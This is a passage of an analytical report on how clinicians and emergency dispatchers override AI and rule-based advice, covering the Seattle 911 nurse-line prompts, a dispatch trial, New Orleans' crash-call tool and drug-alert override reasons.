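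Nearly all the accuracy lost through overriding came from the red marks. Spangler and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had followed every red mark but kept their actual decisions on the orange ones, they would have been right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as if they had followed every mark. Dispatchers did about as well as the model when they overrode an orange mark, but were right roughly 44 percentage points less often than the model when they overrode a red one. The figure for red marks rests on only about 52 cases.

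The paper does not explain why the colours had so little effect. Red and orange both look like warnings, and neither shows a dispatcher how often the model is right. Dispatchers could hardly have learned this from experience, because they saw about 14 marks a month in total across the two centres, and it takes hundreds of cases with known outcomes to distinguish 78% from 67%.

One easy change would be to show dispatchers the figures, for example by writing "right about 8 times in 10" next to a red mark. Another would be to require a second nurse's agreement before a dispatcher overrides a red mark. This requirement would have applied to about 52 decisions in nearly four years, roughly one a month, so it would add very little work. But dispatchers might start following red marks to avoid having to ask, even when they had a good reason not to.

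### How far to trust the result

The main result only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.047), and not reliably. Around 4% to 5% of the vital signs were still missing after the researchers searched hospital records, so they used a program to fill the gaps with plausible values based on similar patients. The program uses random numbers, and Spangler and colleagues report that changing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, can move the result to either side of the significance threshold. They ask readers not to treat significance as a yes-or-no matter, which seems right. The best estimate is a gain of about six points, and the data are compatible with anything from no gain to a gain of about 11.

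The trial was also too small. The researchers planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis, which is less worrying than stopping because the results looked good. Even 1,500 would have been too few to give them the 80% chance they wanted of detecting a rise from 65.3% to 70.3%. By the standard formula, that takes about 1,370 situations in each group, or more than 2,700 in total. When a trial this small finds a significant effect, it tends to overestimate it, because a smaller observed effect would not have been significant.

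Some dispatchers may have tried to get round the randomisation. If the server hid the mark, a dispatcher could press the button again to try to see it. The researchers expected this and programmed the server to keep the same patients in the same group, but a dispatcher could still get a fresh draw by adding another patient. The researchers excluded 350 randomisations because no ambulance had left before the next comparison of the same patients, and 200 of these had started in the control group. In the final groups, dispatchers saw the mark in 660 situations and did not see it in 585. This imbalance probably did not distort the result much, since the patients in the two groups had similar characteristics. If dispatchers did try to get round the randomisation, that would suggest they wanted the advice, since people rarely go to this trouble to see a recommendation they distrust.

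The choice of NEWS matters more for the overrides than any of this. An elderly woman with a broken hip may be in agony and still have nearly normal vital signs, and so a low NEWS. If the nurse who spoke to her persuades the dispatcher to send her the ambulance first, the trial is likely to count that as an error. The model was more likely than dispatchers to prioritise patients with breathing difficulties, infections or fever, or the general complaints of old age. Breathing and temperature both count towards NEWS. Some of the 20-point gap may therefore reflect disagreement about what makes a patient urgent rather than poor judgement by the dispatchers.

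Spangler and colleagues defend NEWS as a fair test because they did not train the model to predict it, but they also write that they chose the 4:2:1:1 weights to make the risk score behave like NEWS. That choice gave the model some advantage over the nurses on this measure. The trial's second measure, a weighted combination of the four outcomes, gave a similar result (69.6% correct with the mark and 63.0% without it, in Uppsala only), but the model was trained to predict those outcomes. A better test of the overrides would be to have experienced nurses listen to both calls, without knowing which patient had the mark, and say which patient should have been sent an ambulance first.

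It is also uncertain whether dispatchers will keep following the tool. The researchers found no significant change over the course of the trial, but they estimated that the odds of following the mark fell by 2% a month (p = 0.07). Over 46 months, a decline at that rate would take the share of marks that dispatchers followed from about 87% to about 73%. The data are also compatible with no decline, so a service that adopted the tool would need to keep measuring how often dispatchers follow it.

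### Overrides without reasons

The stored scores, the dispatch log and the patients' vital signs were enough to calculate the overall value of the overrides, but not to explain any particular one. Spangler and colleagues do not describe any way for dispatchers to record why they passed over the marked patient. With even a few words of explanation for each of the 126 overrides, they could have counted how many concerned severe pain, for example, and how many rested on a nurse's general impression.

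Experience with the centres' older software suggests that providing a field for reasons would not be enough. That software, a rule-based system, proposes a priority for each call and has a field where nurses can explain why they chose a different one. Sjukvårdens Larmcentral's *Verksamhetsplan 2023* (2022), the service's plan for 2023, set a target for nurses to fill in the field at least 95% of the time when they departed from the proposed priority. The remaining 5% allowed for technical problems and other understandable gaps.

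The actual figure in September 2023 was 15.8%, according to Sjukvårdens Larmcentral's *Uppföljning intern kontrollplan 2022* (2023), a follow-up report on the service's internal controls. This was a slight improvement, about a year after managers began sending staff monthly feedback on how they used the system. A year later, Sjukvårdens Larmcentral's *Uppföljning intern kontrollplan 2024* (2024) reported that the share was falling, probably because of a software bug. The plan for 2025 kept the target at 95%, according to Gemensam ambulansdirigeringsnämnd's *Kallelse/föredragningslista* (2024), the agenda papers of the board that oversees the service.

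If a nurse lowers a priority, leaves the reason field empty, and the patient dies while waiting, the empty field is not good evidence that the nurse was careless. In 2023 nurses left it empty in about five out of six decisions to lower a priority, presumably including many good ones, and in 2024 a software fault may have left it empty. The reasons nurses did enter may differ from the missing ones, because nurses may be more likely to record a reason when the decision is easy to justify.

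## Seattle: AI prompts to send callers to a nurse line

The Seattle Fire Department also uses software from Corti, the company behind the Copenhagen alerts, but Seattle's live prompts flag callers who may not need an ambulance right away. Since December 2023, the software has listened to every 911 medical call in the city and prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to nurses at a call centre in Texas. Beekman's *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026), a Seattle Times investigation, brought this to public attention in June 2026.

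### How a caller reaches the nurse line

The Seattle Fire Department opened the nurse line in February 2022 for people with minor injuries and illnesses. A nurse asks about the caller's symptoms and may suggest self-care, a video appointment with a doctor or a visit to a clinic or hospital (Seattle Fire Department, 2022). The nurse can also order an Uber or an ambulance.

A private company, American Medical Response (AMR), carries most of Seattle's less serious patients to hospital, and its parent company runs the nurse line. AMR normally pays penalties when its ambulances arrive late. These came to $1.4 million in 2022, according to Steen (2026) in *Gun violence "crisis" prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant*. That year, the fire department exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from time standards and tracking, as Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question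 FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. A patient who goes through the nurse line can therefore wait hours for an ambulance without AMR paying a penalty.

Suppose a woman rings 911 because her ankle has swollen after a fall. While the dispatcher questions her, the software analyses the call. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the council that the software responds to the caller's words, pace and tone, whereas the Copenhagen model uses only words. If the call seems suitable for the nurse line, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen. The decision takes effect when the dispatcher transfers the call. If the dispatcher ignores the message, the call continues as it would have without the software.

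### The case that the prompts are only advice

The department says that the dispatcher has "the ultimate authority" over each call and that nobody is penalised for ignoring a prompt. The design supports this, because if a distracted dispatcher does nothing, the caller stays in the ordinary 911 process and does not miss out on an ambulance.

Seattle's dispatchers also seem well qualified to disagree with the software. They are firefighters and emergency medical technicians with more than 1,000 hours of extra training, according to the Seattle Fire Department's *Annual Report 2023*. The nurse then provides a second check, but if the nurse decides the patient needs an ambulance, there is no time limit for it to arrive.

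There is good reason to divert some callers, even if they receive less care, because it can get help to others faster. An ambulance sent to someone with a swollen ankle is unavailable to anyone else, and the department responded to 111,319 incidents in 2023, up from 93,233 in 2021.

So dispatchers appear to be free to refuse the advice. It is much less clear whether they refuse it in the right cases.

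### What the rise in transfers shows

In a press release from Corti (2024), the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the company's technology and prompts with "over 50 percent more referrals" to nurse lines. In May 2026 the department told Beekman that the increase was 32%.

Either figure is hard to check without knowing which periods the department compared. The Seattle Fire Department's *2022 Annual Report* counts nearly 6,000 transfers in 2022, when the line was open for about 11 months. Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* reports AMR's 2024 total as about 7,400, only a little over 10% more per month than in 2022. The 32% could still be correct, because transfers may have fallen in 2023, but the percentage depends heavily on the starting period.

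Even if the prompts caused the 32% rise, that would not show that they were good advice. If a prompt only ever suggests transfers, dispatchers who sometimes follow it will transfer more callers, whether it is right or wrong. A spokesperson for Corti said the increase was in line with the department's protocols, but neither the company nor the department has published an audit of the calls.

The department had introduced the prompts to make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more readily than others. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened. Transfers can rise while the differences remain. In an invented example, two dispatchers each handle 100 calls that the software classifies as suitable for the nurse line. Without prompts, the first would transfer 20 and the second 60. With prompts, they transfer 32 and 74. Total transfers rise by about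 a third, from 80 to 106, but the gap between the dispatchers grows from 40 to 42.

The lasting differences between dispatchers are some evidence that they are not simply obeying the software, since the gap would mostly have closed if they had all followed every prompt. But a caller's chance of getting an ambulance still depends on who answers. Some dispatchers are probably transferring too many people, or others too few, and it is not possible to tell which from the published figures.

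Sayre nevertheless told the symposium that "we have now validated that this AI system can work", and proposed extending it to more serious calls. This seems premature on the published evidence. The prompts had not achieved their stated aim, and a year later the department still had no figures to share on whether they helped or harmed callers.

### Why prompts towards less care need different checks

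When a Seattle dispatcher acts on a wrong prompt, a sick person gets too little help and no crew goes out to discover the mistake. The service will not learn of these mistakes in its ordinary work, so it has to search for them. In Copenhagen, a crew sent on a false alert finds that the patient is not in cardiac arrest, so the mistake wastes a journey but is noticed.

The two kinds of prompt also need different thresholds. Copenhagen accepted many false alerts because missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than sending an ambulance unnecessarily. By the same reasoning, software should suggest withholding an ambulance only when the caller almost certainly doesn't need one, even if it then misses many callers who could safely have spoken to a nurse.

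Most systems that ask for a reason ask for it when someone overrides the advice. Seattle should reverse this too, because the risk there comes from accepting the prompt, and an override gives the caller the normal response. If dispatchers have to justify anything, it should be the transfer, perhaps by confirming that the patient is breathing normally and has no chest pain. Making them justify a refusal would push them towards transferring callers to avoid the extra work.

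Reviewers should likewise concentrate on the prompts that dispatchers followed. If the 32% increase is right and the prompts caused all of it, about 1,800 of the 7,400 transfers in 2024 would not have happened without them. If 1% of those patients had an urgent condition, that would be 18 people a year, or one or two a month across the whole dispatch centre, too few for any one dispatcher to notice a pattern. But if clinicians reviewed a random sample of 300 prompted transfers, followed up the patients and found no urgent cases, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of prompted transfers involved an urgent condition. Such a review seems modest for a department that pays Corti about $260,000 a year.

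The department could also ask for prompts that warn against a transfer. As officials describe the system, it suggests transfers but does not warn a dispatcher who is about to transfer someone with signs of a heart attack. As with drug alerts, the dispatcher may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the transfer is appropriate.

### The death of Pamela Hogan

Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 in 2022. A dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, and she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance despite calling back several times. She never received care and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR for wrongful death. Beekman reports in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that both denied the allegations, partly because the time and cause of her death were unclear. AMR settled in the summer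 of 2026.

Live AI prompts began in December 2023, so they did not influence her transfer. In 2022 the department was already using custom Corti software for call-taking, but used Corti's AI only to check the quality of completed calls. *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), a summary in the OECD's incident database that is labelled as AI-generated, wrongly claims that the use of the AI contributed to a wrongful death lawsuit.

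The case is evidence about the nurse line. An exemption in AMR's contract with the city allowed a wait of more than ten hours, and it still applies. The AI prompts are relevant because they send more callers to the nurse line, including some whom a dispatcher would not otherwise have sent there.

### What Seattle records, and what it has told the public

At the council hearing in September 2026, Scoggins said that transferred calls "are now out of our system" and that AMR was responsible for tracking them. KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a gap in oversight. Steen reports that a presenter at the hearing said of a diverted call, "It's gone", and gives an estimated total of 9,000 such calls.

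AMR keeps some records. According to its 2024 figures, reported by Firehouse, 14% of transferred calls, or about 1,000, ended with a ride-share trip to an emergency room. These transfers were not necessarily mistakes, because a patient can need a hospital without needing an ambulance. But an investigator would want to know how many of those patients the hospitals admitted.

Neither the department nor Corti has published a count of prompts that dispatchers followed, ignored or later found to be wrong. Some of the necessary data must exist, since Sayre could not have known that dispatchers still differed without separate counts of their transfers. It is not publicly known whether the system stores each prompt with the dispatcher's response. If it does not, a caller's family could obtain the recording of a call and still not learn whether the software had suggested the transfer.

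Other agencies publish more. CONFIRE, a Californian dispatch agency that uses call codes rather than AI to decide who is eligible for its nurse line, reported 538 transfers in October 2025. Of these, 126 ended early because the caller hung up, the line dropped or someone declared an emergency. An earlier report from CONFIRE (2025) compares how many calls were eligible with how many dispatchers transferred. The October figures would be more useful if they counted emergencies separately, since only those suggest that the caller should not have been transferred, but outsiders can still use them to decide what to ask about.

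Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, wants the city to track waits for ambulances ordered by nurses and to consider time standards for them. AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change. Tracking these waits would address what happened to Hogan, but to evaluate the AI, the city would also need to record which transfers followed a prompt. Officials told the hearing that the University of Washington was evaluating the program but gave no details. Sayre is also a professor there, so it matters who is doing the evaluation.

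Callers do not know that software is analysing what they say, and in June the department's website had no notice about it. The fire chief's message in the 2023 annual report did mention "an AI component" that would route calls more quickly, and The Urbanist found Corti on the city's list of AI pilots, with a description that mentioned audio analysis of non-emergency calls. Neither source mentioned that the software analysed every emergency medical call and suggested who should not get an ambulance right away.

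Under Seattle's surveillance ordinance, the city reviews technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The City Auditor has published a review of the department's ordinary dispatch software, which recommends which vehicles to send (Garcia's *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, 2022). The city has not reviewed Corti's software under the ordinance.

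In a 2019 memo, a city technology officer told the department that using AI on medical calls posed equity risks and recommended planning to share details with the public, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The memo listed accents, disabilities and race as possible sources of bias, and experts have now called on the department to suspend the software until a public evaluation is complete (FireRescue1's *Tech officer*, 2026). The concern about accents is plausible because many of the cardiac arrests that Corti's model missed in Copenhagen involved language barriers. Software that cannot process a caller's speech accurately may also miss the words that show the call is serious.

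Disclosure would not give callers much choice. As the law professor Ryan Calo told Beekman, people call 911 because they have to. A recorded notice at the start of every call would also take seconds that some patients cannot spare. It would make more sense for dispatchers to tell callers about the prompt when transferring them, while they can still object, and for the department to explain the system on its website. People harmed after a transfer cannot ask for the record of a prompt if they don't know that prompts exist.

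### New Orleans: a narrower tool with no dispatcher

The 911 agency in New Orleans, the Orleans Parish Communication District, lets software speak to some callers directly. A single car crash can produce many calls, and the tool is meant to stop them from filling the queue. Tyler (2026) reports in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* that the tool, made by Carbyne, takes a call only if all the operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a reported crash that responders are already heading to.

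The software asks whether the person is calling about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human operator. The software tells callers who answer "yes" that the agency knows about the crash, asks them to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and says they may otherwise hang up. The agency still logs and records the call.

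In New Orleans, no dispatcher approves the decision to let a caller go, so the city formally has less human control than Seattle. Its tool may well be safer, though, because the caller hears the question and can correct a wrong assumption, a confused or silent caller goes back to the human queue, and help is already on its way to the crash. The tool could still fail if an injured passenger said "yes" and hung up, or if a caller mistook a second crash for the first.

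In late July 2026, the Shreveport Times reported in a headline that New Orleans "will use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human". The agency called the article "highly inaccurate" and said that it had already used the tool for two years, and only for this narrow category of calls (Poltorak, 2026, *911 gets an AI assist*). The newspaper updated its story in August with the agency's account of the conditions. The agency also described the tool as a success, but its statement did not include how many callers hung up or how many of them turned out to need help, which it could find out from the recordings it keeps.

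## Drug safety alerts: what recorded override reasons show

Hospitals have recorded millions of reasons for overrides, far more than dispatch centres have. For more than 20 years, prescribing software has prompted doctors to give a reason when they dismiss a warning, so these alerts are the longest test of whether recorded reasons are useful. Most of the warnings come from fixed rules, not machine learning.

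### From order to recorded reason

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes how drug allergy alerts work at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which has a 1,306-bed hospital. For example, if a doctor there orders codeine for a patient whose record lists a morphine allergy, the software halts the order and shows an alert because the two drugs belong to the same class. The doctor can agree with the alert, or override it and choose a reason from a list. The hospital's database then stores the drug, the recorded allergy, the doctor's response and the reason.

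Some other hospitals make the reason compulsory, and some let doctors type a comment. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*, Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018) studied intensive care units where doctors could override an alert without explanation or choose one of up to six reasons. Doctors who chose a reason couldn't add a comment.

Doctors in Birmingham received 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023 and overrode 98.9% of them. Fewer than one in ten alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record. The others concerned a related drug, as in the codeine example. When the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, doctors still overrode 98.5% of alerts.

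### How often the overrides were right

Reviewers can judge whether an override was appropriate only by comparing it with the patient's chart. In an outpatient review published in 2013, researchers found that prescribers had overridden 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 53%. They checked 600 of the overrides against the charts and judged an average of 53% appropriate.

That average combines types of alert with very different results. Prescribers overrode 78.0% of the alerts about kidney function, which typically recommend a lower dose or a different drug, and 77.4% of the allergy alerts. But only 12% of the kidney overrides were appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. If the sample was representative, prescribers wrongly dismissed about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts and about six of every 100 allergy alerts, a difference that the almost identical override rates do not show.

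A three-year review at a 793-bed teaching hospital found much the same among inpatients. Doctors overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. Overrides were appropriate 98% of the time for duplicate drugs and 96.5% for allergies, but only 2.2% for kidney-related advice. One likely explanation is that doctors can often dismiss an allergy alert because of something they already know, such as that the patient took the drug last month. Kidney advice depends on a laboratory result and a calculation, and the doctor may not have checked the result or done the calculation before the alert appeared.

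These judgements depend on the reviewers' criteria. Rehr and colleagues counted an interaction override as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk of the relevant harm, however rare that harm was. An intensive care doctor who was already monitoring the patient's heart might reasonably disagree. Inappropriate overrides do not always cause injury, although Masud and colleagues cite earlier research linking them to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs.

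### Why the recorded reasons are poor evidence

*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers a year of data from ten American health care organisations. Prescribers received over three million drug-interaction alerts and overrode 91% of them. The organisations offered 177 different override reasons in total, in lists ranging from three to 100 options.

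Half of the 177 reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions. A doctor dismissing an interaction alert could choose "Patient is NOT Pregnant" or "Insurance information incorrect", because many sites used a single list for every kind of medication alert. Some sites said their software allowed only one list, and others had never set up a second. Prescribers chose an irrelevant reason 84,911 times, about 4% of all the reasons they gave. This count includes only the obvious mistakes, since a doctor who clicks the first option without reading it may well pick one that sounds sensible.

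Three kinds of reason made up 78% of the answers: the prescriber would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. One site, which required a reason for each override, supplied about two-thirds of the answers, so the totals mostly reflect the options on its list rather than how American doctors think. "Will monitor" and its variants were the most common answers overall, although only five of the ten sites offered them.

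Requiring prescribers to give a reason for an override does not ensure that the reason is true. Wright and colleagues cite research in which prescribers who had to type a reason often entered a space or random characters. Doctors in Birmingham told Masud and colleagues that they often anticipate a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

The Birmingham figures suggest this happens often. The most common reason for overriding an allergy alert was "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (42.8%), which seems to have been written for a different kind of alert. The next was "Chart Review: No action" (29.1%), which Wright and colleagues classify as a reason for people who are not ordering a drug.

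Only 0.4% of the overrides carried the reason "Allergy information not correct". Yet in 52% of all alerts, the patient had already received the same drug since the hospital recorded the allergy. Doctors may have given some of those doses knowingly, with precautions, but the override reasons probably still understate how many allergy records were wrong or out of date.

A catch-all option can obscure the reasons for overrides even more. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care. Prescribers chose "other" 98 times and typed an explanation in only 18 cases.

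Many override reasons are promises to do something later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times, and in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. An investigator would have to check the patient's later records to see whether the doctor did so.

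Some of the sites studied by Wright and colleagues let prescribers override an alert with the reason "Defer to pharmacist" or "Defer to primary physician", but the software did not necessarily send the alert to that person or ask them to accept responsibility for it. An override recorded with one of these reasons is therefore not evidence that the pharmacist or physician knew about the alert.

Some recorded reasons are more informative. In a study by Rehr and colleagues, doctors chose "Inaccurate warning" for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. The researchers checked the 93 of these that involved allergies, doses or interactions.

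| Type of alert | Overrides checked | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |

Only 22 of the 493 prescribers chose this reason, and the five who used it most also used many other reasons, so they were probably choosing it deliberately. An unusual answer is more useful here than a common one, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to give it. The zero for interactions partly reflects the strict criteria. The doctors may have meant that the warning was not worth acting on, while the reviewers asked whether the risk existed.

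### Four purposes that conflict

Wright and colleagues give four common purposes for asking prescribers to explain an override:

- to document that the prescriber knew about the risk and had a rationale, in case the patient comes to harm
- to tell colleagues, such as the pharmacist, that the prescriber has considered the problem
- to make the prescriber think again
- to collect data for improving the alerts

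Hospitals usually try to serve all four with one box, although each needs a different kind of answer. Doctors who expect their answer to be used in judging their conduct have a reason to choose "Benefit outweighs risk" even when they think the alert is useless. The people who maintain the alerts would much rather know when doctors find an alert useless.

Pharmacists need override reasons that tell them about the particular patient, for example that the doctor has halved the dose and ordered a blood test for Thursday, while analysts want a short list of standard codes that they can count. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) note that pharmacists reviewing orders often find prescribers' reasons ambiguous. Pharmacists outside hospitals may see no reasons at all, because prescribing systems rarely send them to outpatient pharmacies.

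Asking for a reason can make prescribers think, but only if they rarely have to make the effort. A doctor who overrides nine alerts in ten will learn the quickest way past the reason box, which makes the recorded reasons less useful to everyone else. If the hospital makes the box optional, it gets fewer reasons. At the eight sites where reasons were optional, prescribers gave one for between 8% and 82% of overrides.

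Hospitals would do better to separate the purposes. They could require a written justification for a few very dangerous drug combinations and, for all other alerts, offer an optional button that reports a faulty alert to the maintenance team. If a doctor defers to a pharmacist, the software could require the doctor to name the pharmacist and the pharmacist to approve the order, as Wright and colleagues recommend. They also suggest letting doctors order monitoring tests from within the alert. The record would then contain an order for a test, which is much better evidence than a promise to monitor.

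Wright and colleagues had no data on whether recorded reasons serve any of the four purposes. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review of evidence on preventing harm from drugs, found only single-site studies showing that it is feasible to require justifications for high-severity alerts.

### A common set of categories

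Researchers can't easily compare override reasons if every hospital words them differently. In *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) propose a common set of categories. They gathered reasons from 30 articles and six organisations and sorted them into six domains with 27 subdomains. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality funded the work, but the taxonomy is not its official position.

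| Domain | Examples of recorded reasons |
|---|---|
| The advice does not apply to the patient | "Patient tolerated before", "Received at outside facility" |
| The advice came at the wrong time or to the wrong person | "I have not yet seen the patient", "Not appropriate provider" |
| The recipient disagrees with the evidence | "Physician objection to guidelines" |
| The recipient is concerned about the effect on the patient's health | "Benefit outweighs risk", "Will monitor" |
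| The advice conflicts with the patient's preferences or values | "Cultural concerns", "Anxiety/fear" |
| The advice is inconvenient or not feasible | "Cost concerns", "Equipment or supplies not available" |

The domains help a hospital decide what to fix. If most overrides fall in the second domain, the hospital should show the alert later or to someone else. If most fall in the sixth, the alert's medical content may be fine, and the hospital may need to help patients with the cost.

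The taxonomy also covers patients who receive advice directly, for example through an app. Boxwala and colleagues found few recorded reasons that explained a patient's refusal, so they drew some categories from research on why people do not follow medical advice. They keep "Patient refuses" outside the six domains because it does not identify the patient's motives.

The categories are for analysts, and Boxwala and colleagues say the wording is unsuitable for showing to doctors or patients. Somebody therefore has to translate each hospital's reasons into the taxonomy, which can be difficult. For example, Wright and colleagues class "Contraindicated" as agreement with the alert, presumably because the doctor accepts that the new drug is unsafe. Boxwala and colleagues class it as a reason why the advice does not apply, because the patient has a condition that rules out whatever the software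 recommended. Each reading makes sense for a different kind of alert, so an analyst who has the reason without the text of the alert can mistake agreement for disagreement, or the reverse.

### The CDS Hooks feedback message

Hospitals often buy decision support from outside suppliers, who need to know what users did with the advice. *CDS Hooks*, a specification from the health data standards organisation HL7, covers this exchange. When a doctor takes a certain step, such as signing a prescription, the hospital's software sends a request to the supplier's service. The service returns its advice as one or more "cards", ideally within about half a second. The hospital's software can then send back a feedback message.

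In this invented example, a doctor prescribes an antibiotic to a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The card suggests ordering a clotting test, and the doctor dismisses it.

| Field | Required? | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Yes | The card's unique identifier | Card 9368 |
| Outcome | Yes | "Accepted" or "overridden" | Overridden |
| Accepted suggestions | If accepted | Identifiers of the suggestions the user took | None |
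| Override reason | No | A code from the list supplied with the card | Will monitor |
| Comment | No | Text typed by the user | "Clotting test already booked" |
| Time | Yes | When the user acted | 3 March 2026, 10:05:31 |

The specification has no standard list of reasons, so each supplier writes its own. A doctor can also dismiss a card without giving a reason, and the message then contains only the card, the outcome and the time.

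The message doesn't identify the doctor or the patient, but the hospital's original request normally does, so a supplier that has kept the request and linked it to the card can work out who they were. Knowing the doctor is useful because a few prescribers can account for a large fraction of overrides, as Cho (2014) found for alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function. A hospital with that pattern might do better to talk to those prescribers than to redesign the alert.

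There is also no field for the version of the rules or model that produced the card. If the supplier updates its model in April, it can later reconstruct the advice behind a March override only if it kept its own record of which version was running in March.

Ignored cards generate no message, partly because, HL7 says, the user might still act on the card later. Suppose a service sends 100 cards, and doctors accept a suggestion on 20, dismiss 30 and ignore 50. The supplier receives 50 messages and calculates an override rate of 60%, although doctors have not followed 80% of the advice. It knows the other 50 cards got no reply, but it can't tell whether doctors ignored them or never saw them, because the hospital's software may not display every card.

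The two permitted outcomes also don't cover every case. "Accepted" means that the user took one of the card's suggestions, and the message must identify which. Some cards contain a warning but no suggestion. If a doctor reads such a warning, closes it and cancels the prescription, as the supplier hoped, the hospital's software cannot report the card as accepted. It can only report an override or nothing. The specification also allows a service to return changes that the hospital's software may apply automatically, without showing them to anyone. These changes have no card, so they cannot appear in the feedback.

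The message was designed to help suppliers improve their advice, and privacy is a good reason to send them as little as possible. A hospital that wants a full override record should keep its own, including the user, the model version, what was on the screen and what the doctor finally prescribed. The next version of the standard will probably not remove this need, because HL7's *CDSHooks Feedback*, a page from the current draft, has the same fields and the same two outcomes, plus an optional slot for any extra information that hospitals and suppliers agree to include.

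### From rude comments to a repaired alert

Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues show in *Cranky comments* what hospitals can learn by reading override comments. A student researcher at Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston, noticed that some doctors typed angry comments when they dismissed alerts. One wrote "you are stupid" in response to an alert that recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for a patient who was already taking one.

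Another of these alerts concerned digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when the patient's potassium is low. The alert was supposed to appear if a patient on digoxin had a potassium level below 3.0 or no potassium test in the past 90 days. One doctor commented, "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3".

The researchers checked the records and found that a fault triggered the alert whenever the potassium field contained a word instead of a number, whatever the patient's actual level. Laboratories sometimes enter a word such as "hemolyzed", which means that blood cells in the sample burst and made the result unreliable. The maintenance team changed the rule to require a number below 3.0, and the alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

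The recorded reason "K is 4.3" showed the team where to look. They would have been unlikely to find the problem from a list of standard reasons, because "inaccurate warning" would have shown only that something was wrong.

The fall in alerts doesn't show whether the repair also removed useful ones. A patient whose only recent sample was spoiled still has no usable potassium result, which is one of the problems the alert was meant to catch. As Aaron and colleagues describe the new rule, it may also have removed reminders to test patients who had no recent result. The team could have checked by reviewing 50 of the removed alerts and counting how many of those patients needed a test.

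The digoxin rule was one of many with faults. Of the network's 282 active rules, 120 had at least ten comments. The researchers found that 62 of these were broken and another 13 could be improved, together 27% of all active rules. They called a rule "broken" if they found at least one alert that contradicted the rule's own description, so a broken rule could still have been right most of the time. They did not examine the 162 rules with fewer comments, some of which may also have had faults.

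Aaron and colleagues also tried to find the faulty rules automatically. Ranking rules by how often doctors commented did worse than chance. Ranking them by the share of comments that contained irritated words or punctuation worked much better. Of the top 20 rules in that ranking, 16 were faulty, compared with an expected 12 or 13 in a random ranking. A machine-learning classifier found 17. The network decided it didn't need the classifier because staff could read every comment. The 120 rules had received about 55 comments a day, averaging 25 characters each.

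Language models may be useful when there are more comments to read. *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data* (2025) tested ChatGPT on 778 comments typed by doctors and nurses at Stanford Hospital in response to AI alerts about deteriorating patients. But sorting comments into themes is the easier part of the job. In the digoxin case, someone then had to open the patients' records and find the word "hemolyzed". A current model with access to the records and the rule's code could plausibly do that too, and testing this would be more valuable.

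Counting overrides can show a hospital which alerts to examine first. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The worst warned staff that nobody had verified a patient's home medications, and they overrode it 99% of the time, almost 300,000 times in six months. An expert panel found that this happened because doctors were opening the medication list before the pharmacists had finished their part of the job. Four of the eight most persistently overridden alerts existed to satisfy regulations, so the clinic could not simply switch them off.

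### Removing alerts without losing the useful ones

Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient had received the same drug before. The lower figure is safer to use because it counts only patients who received the drug after the hospital had recorded the allergy. But the study did not check how the patients fared, so the earlier doses do not show that they tolerated the drug. Masud and colleagues also acknowledge that doctors may have been overriding alerts automatically. If so, the earlier doses partly reflect that habit and are weaker evidence that the drug was safe.

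Correcting the allergy list would be better than suppressing alerts one at a time. In the intensive care units, doctors correctly dismissed 40 allergy alerts as inaccurate, but staff corrected only one of the allergy records during the patient's stay. The hospital's previous software had offered to remove an allergy when a doctor overrode an alert because the patient did not have it, but the new software did not. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) discusses systems that would suggest corrections from the patient's history. It seems sensible to let software suggest a correction but require a clinician to confirm it, because deleting a real allergy would remove every future warning about it.

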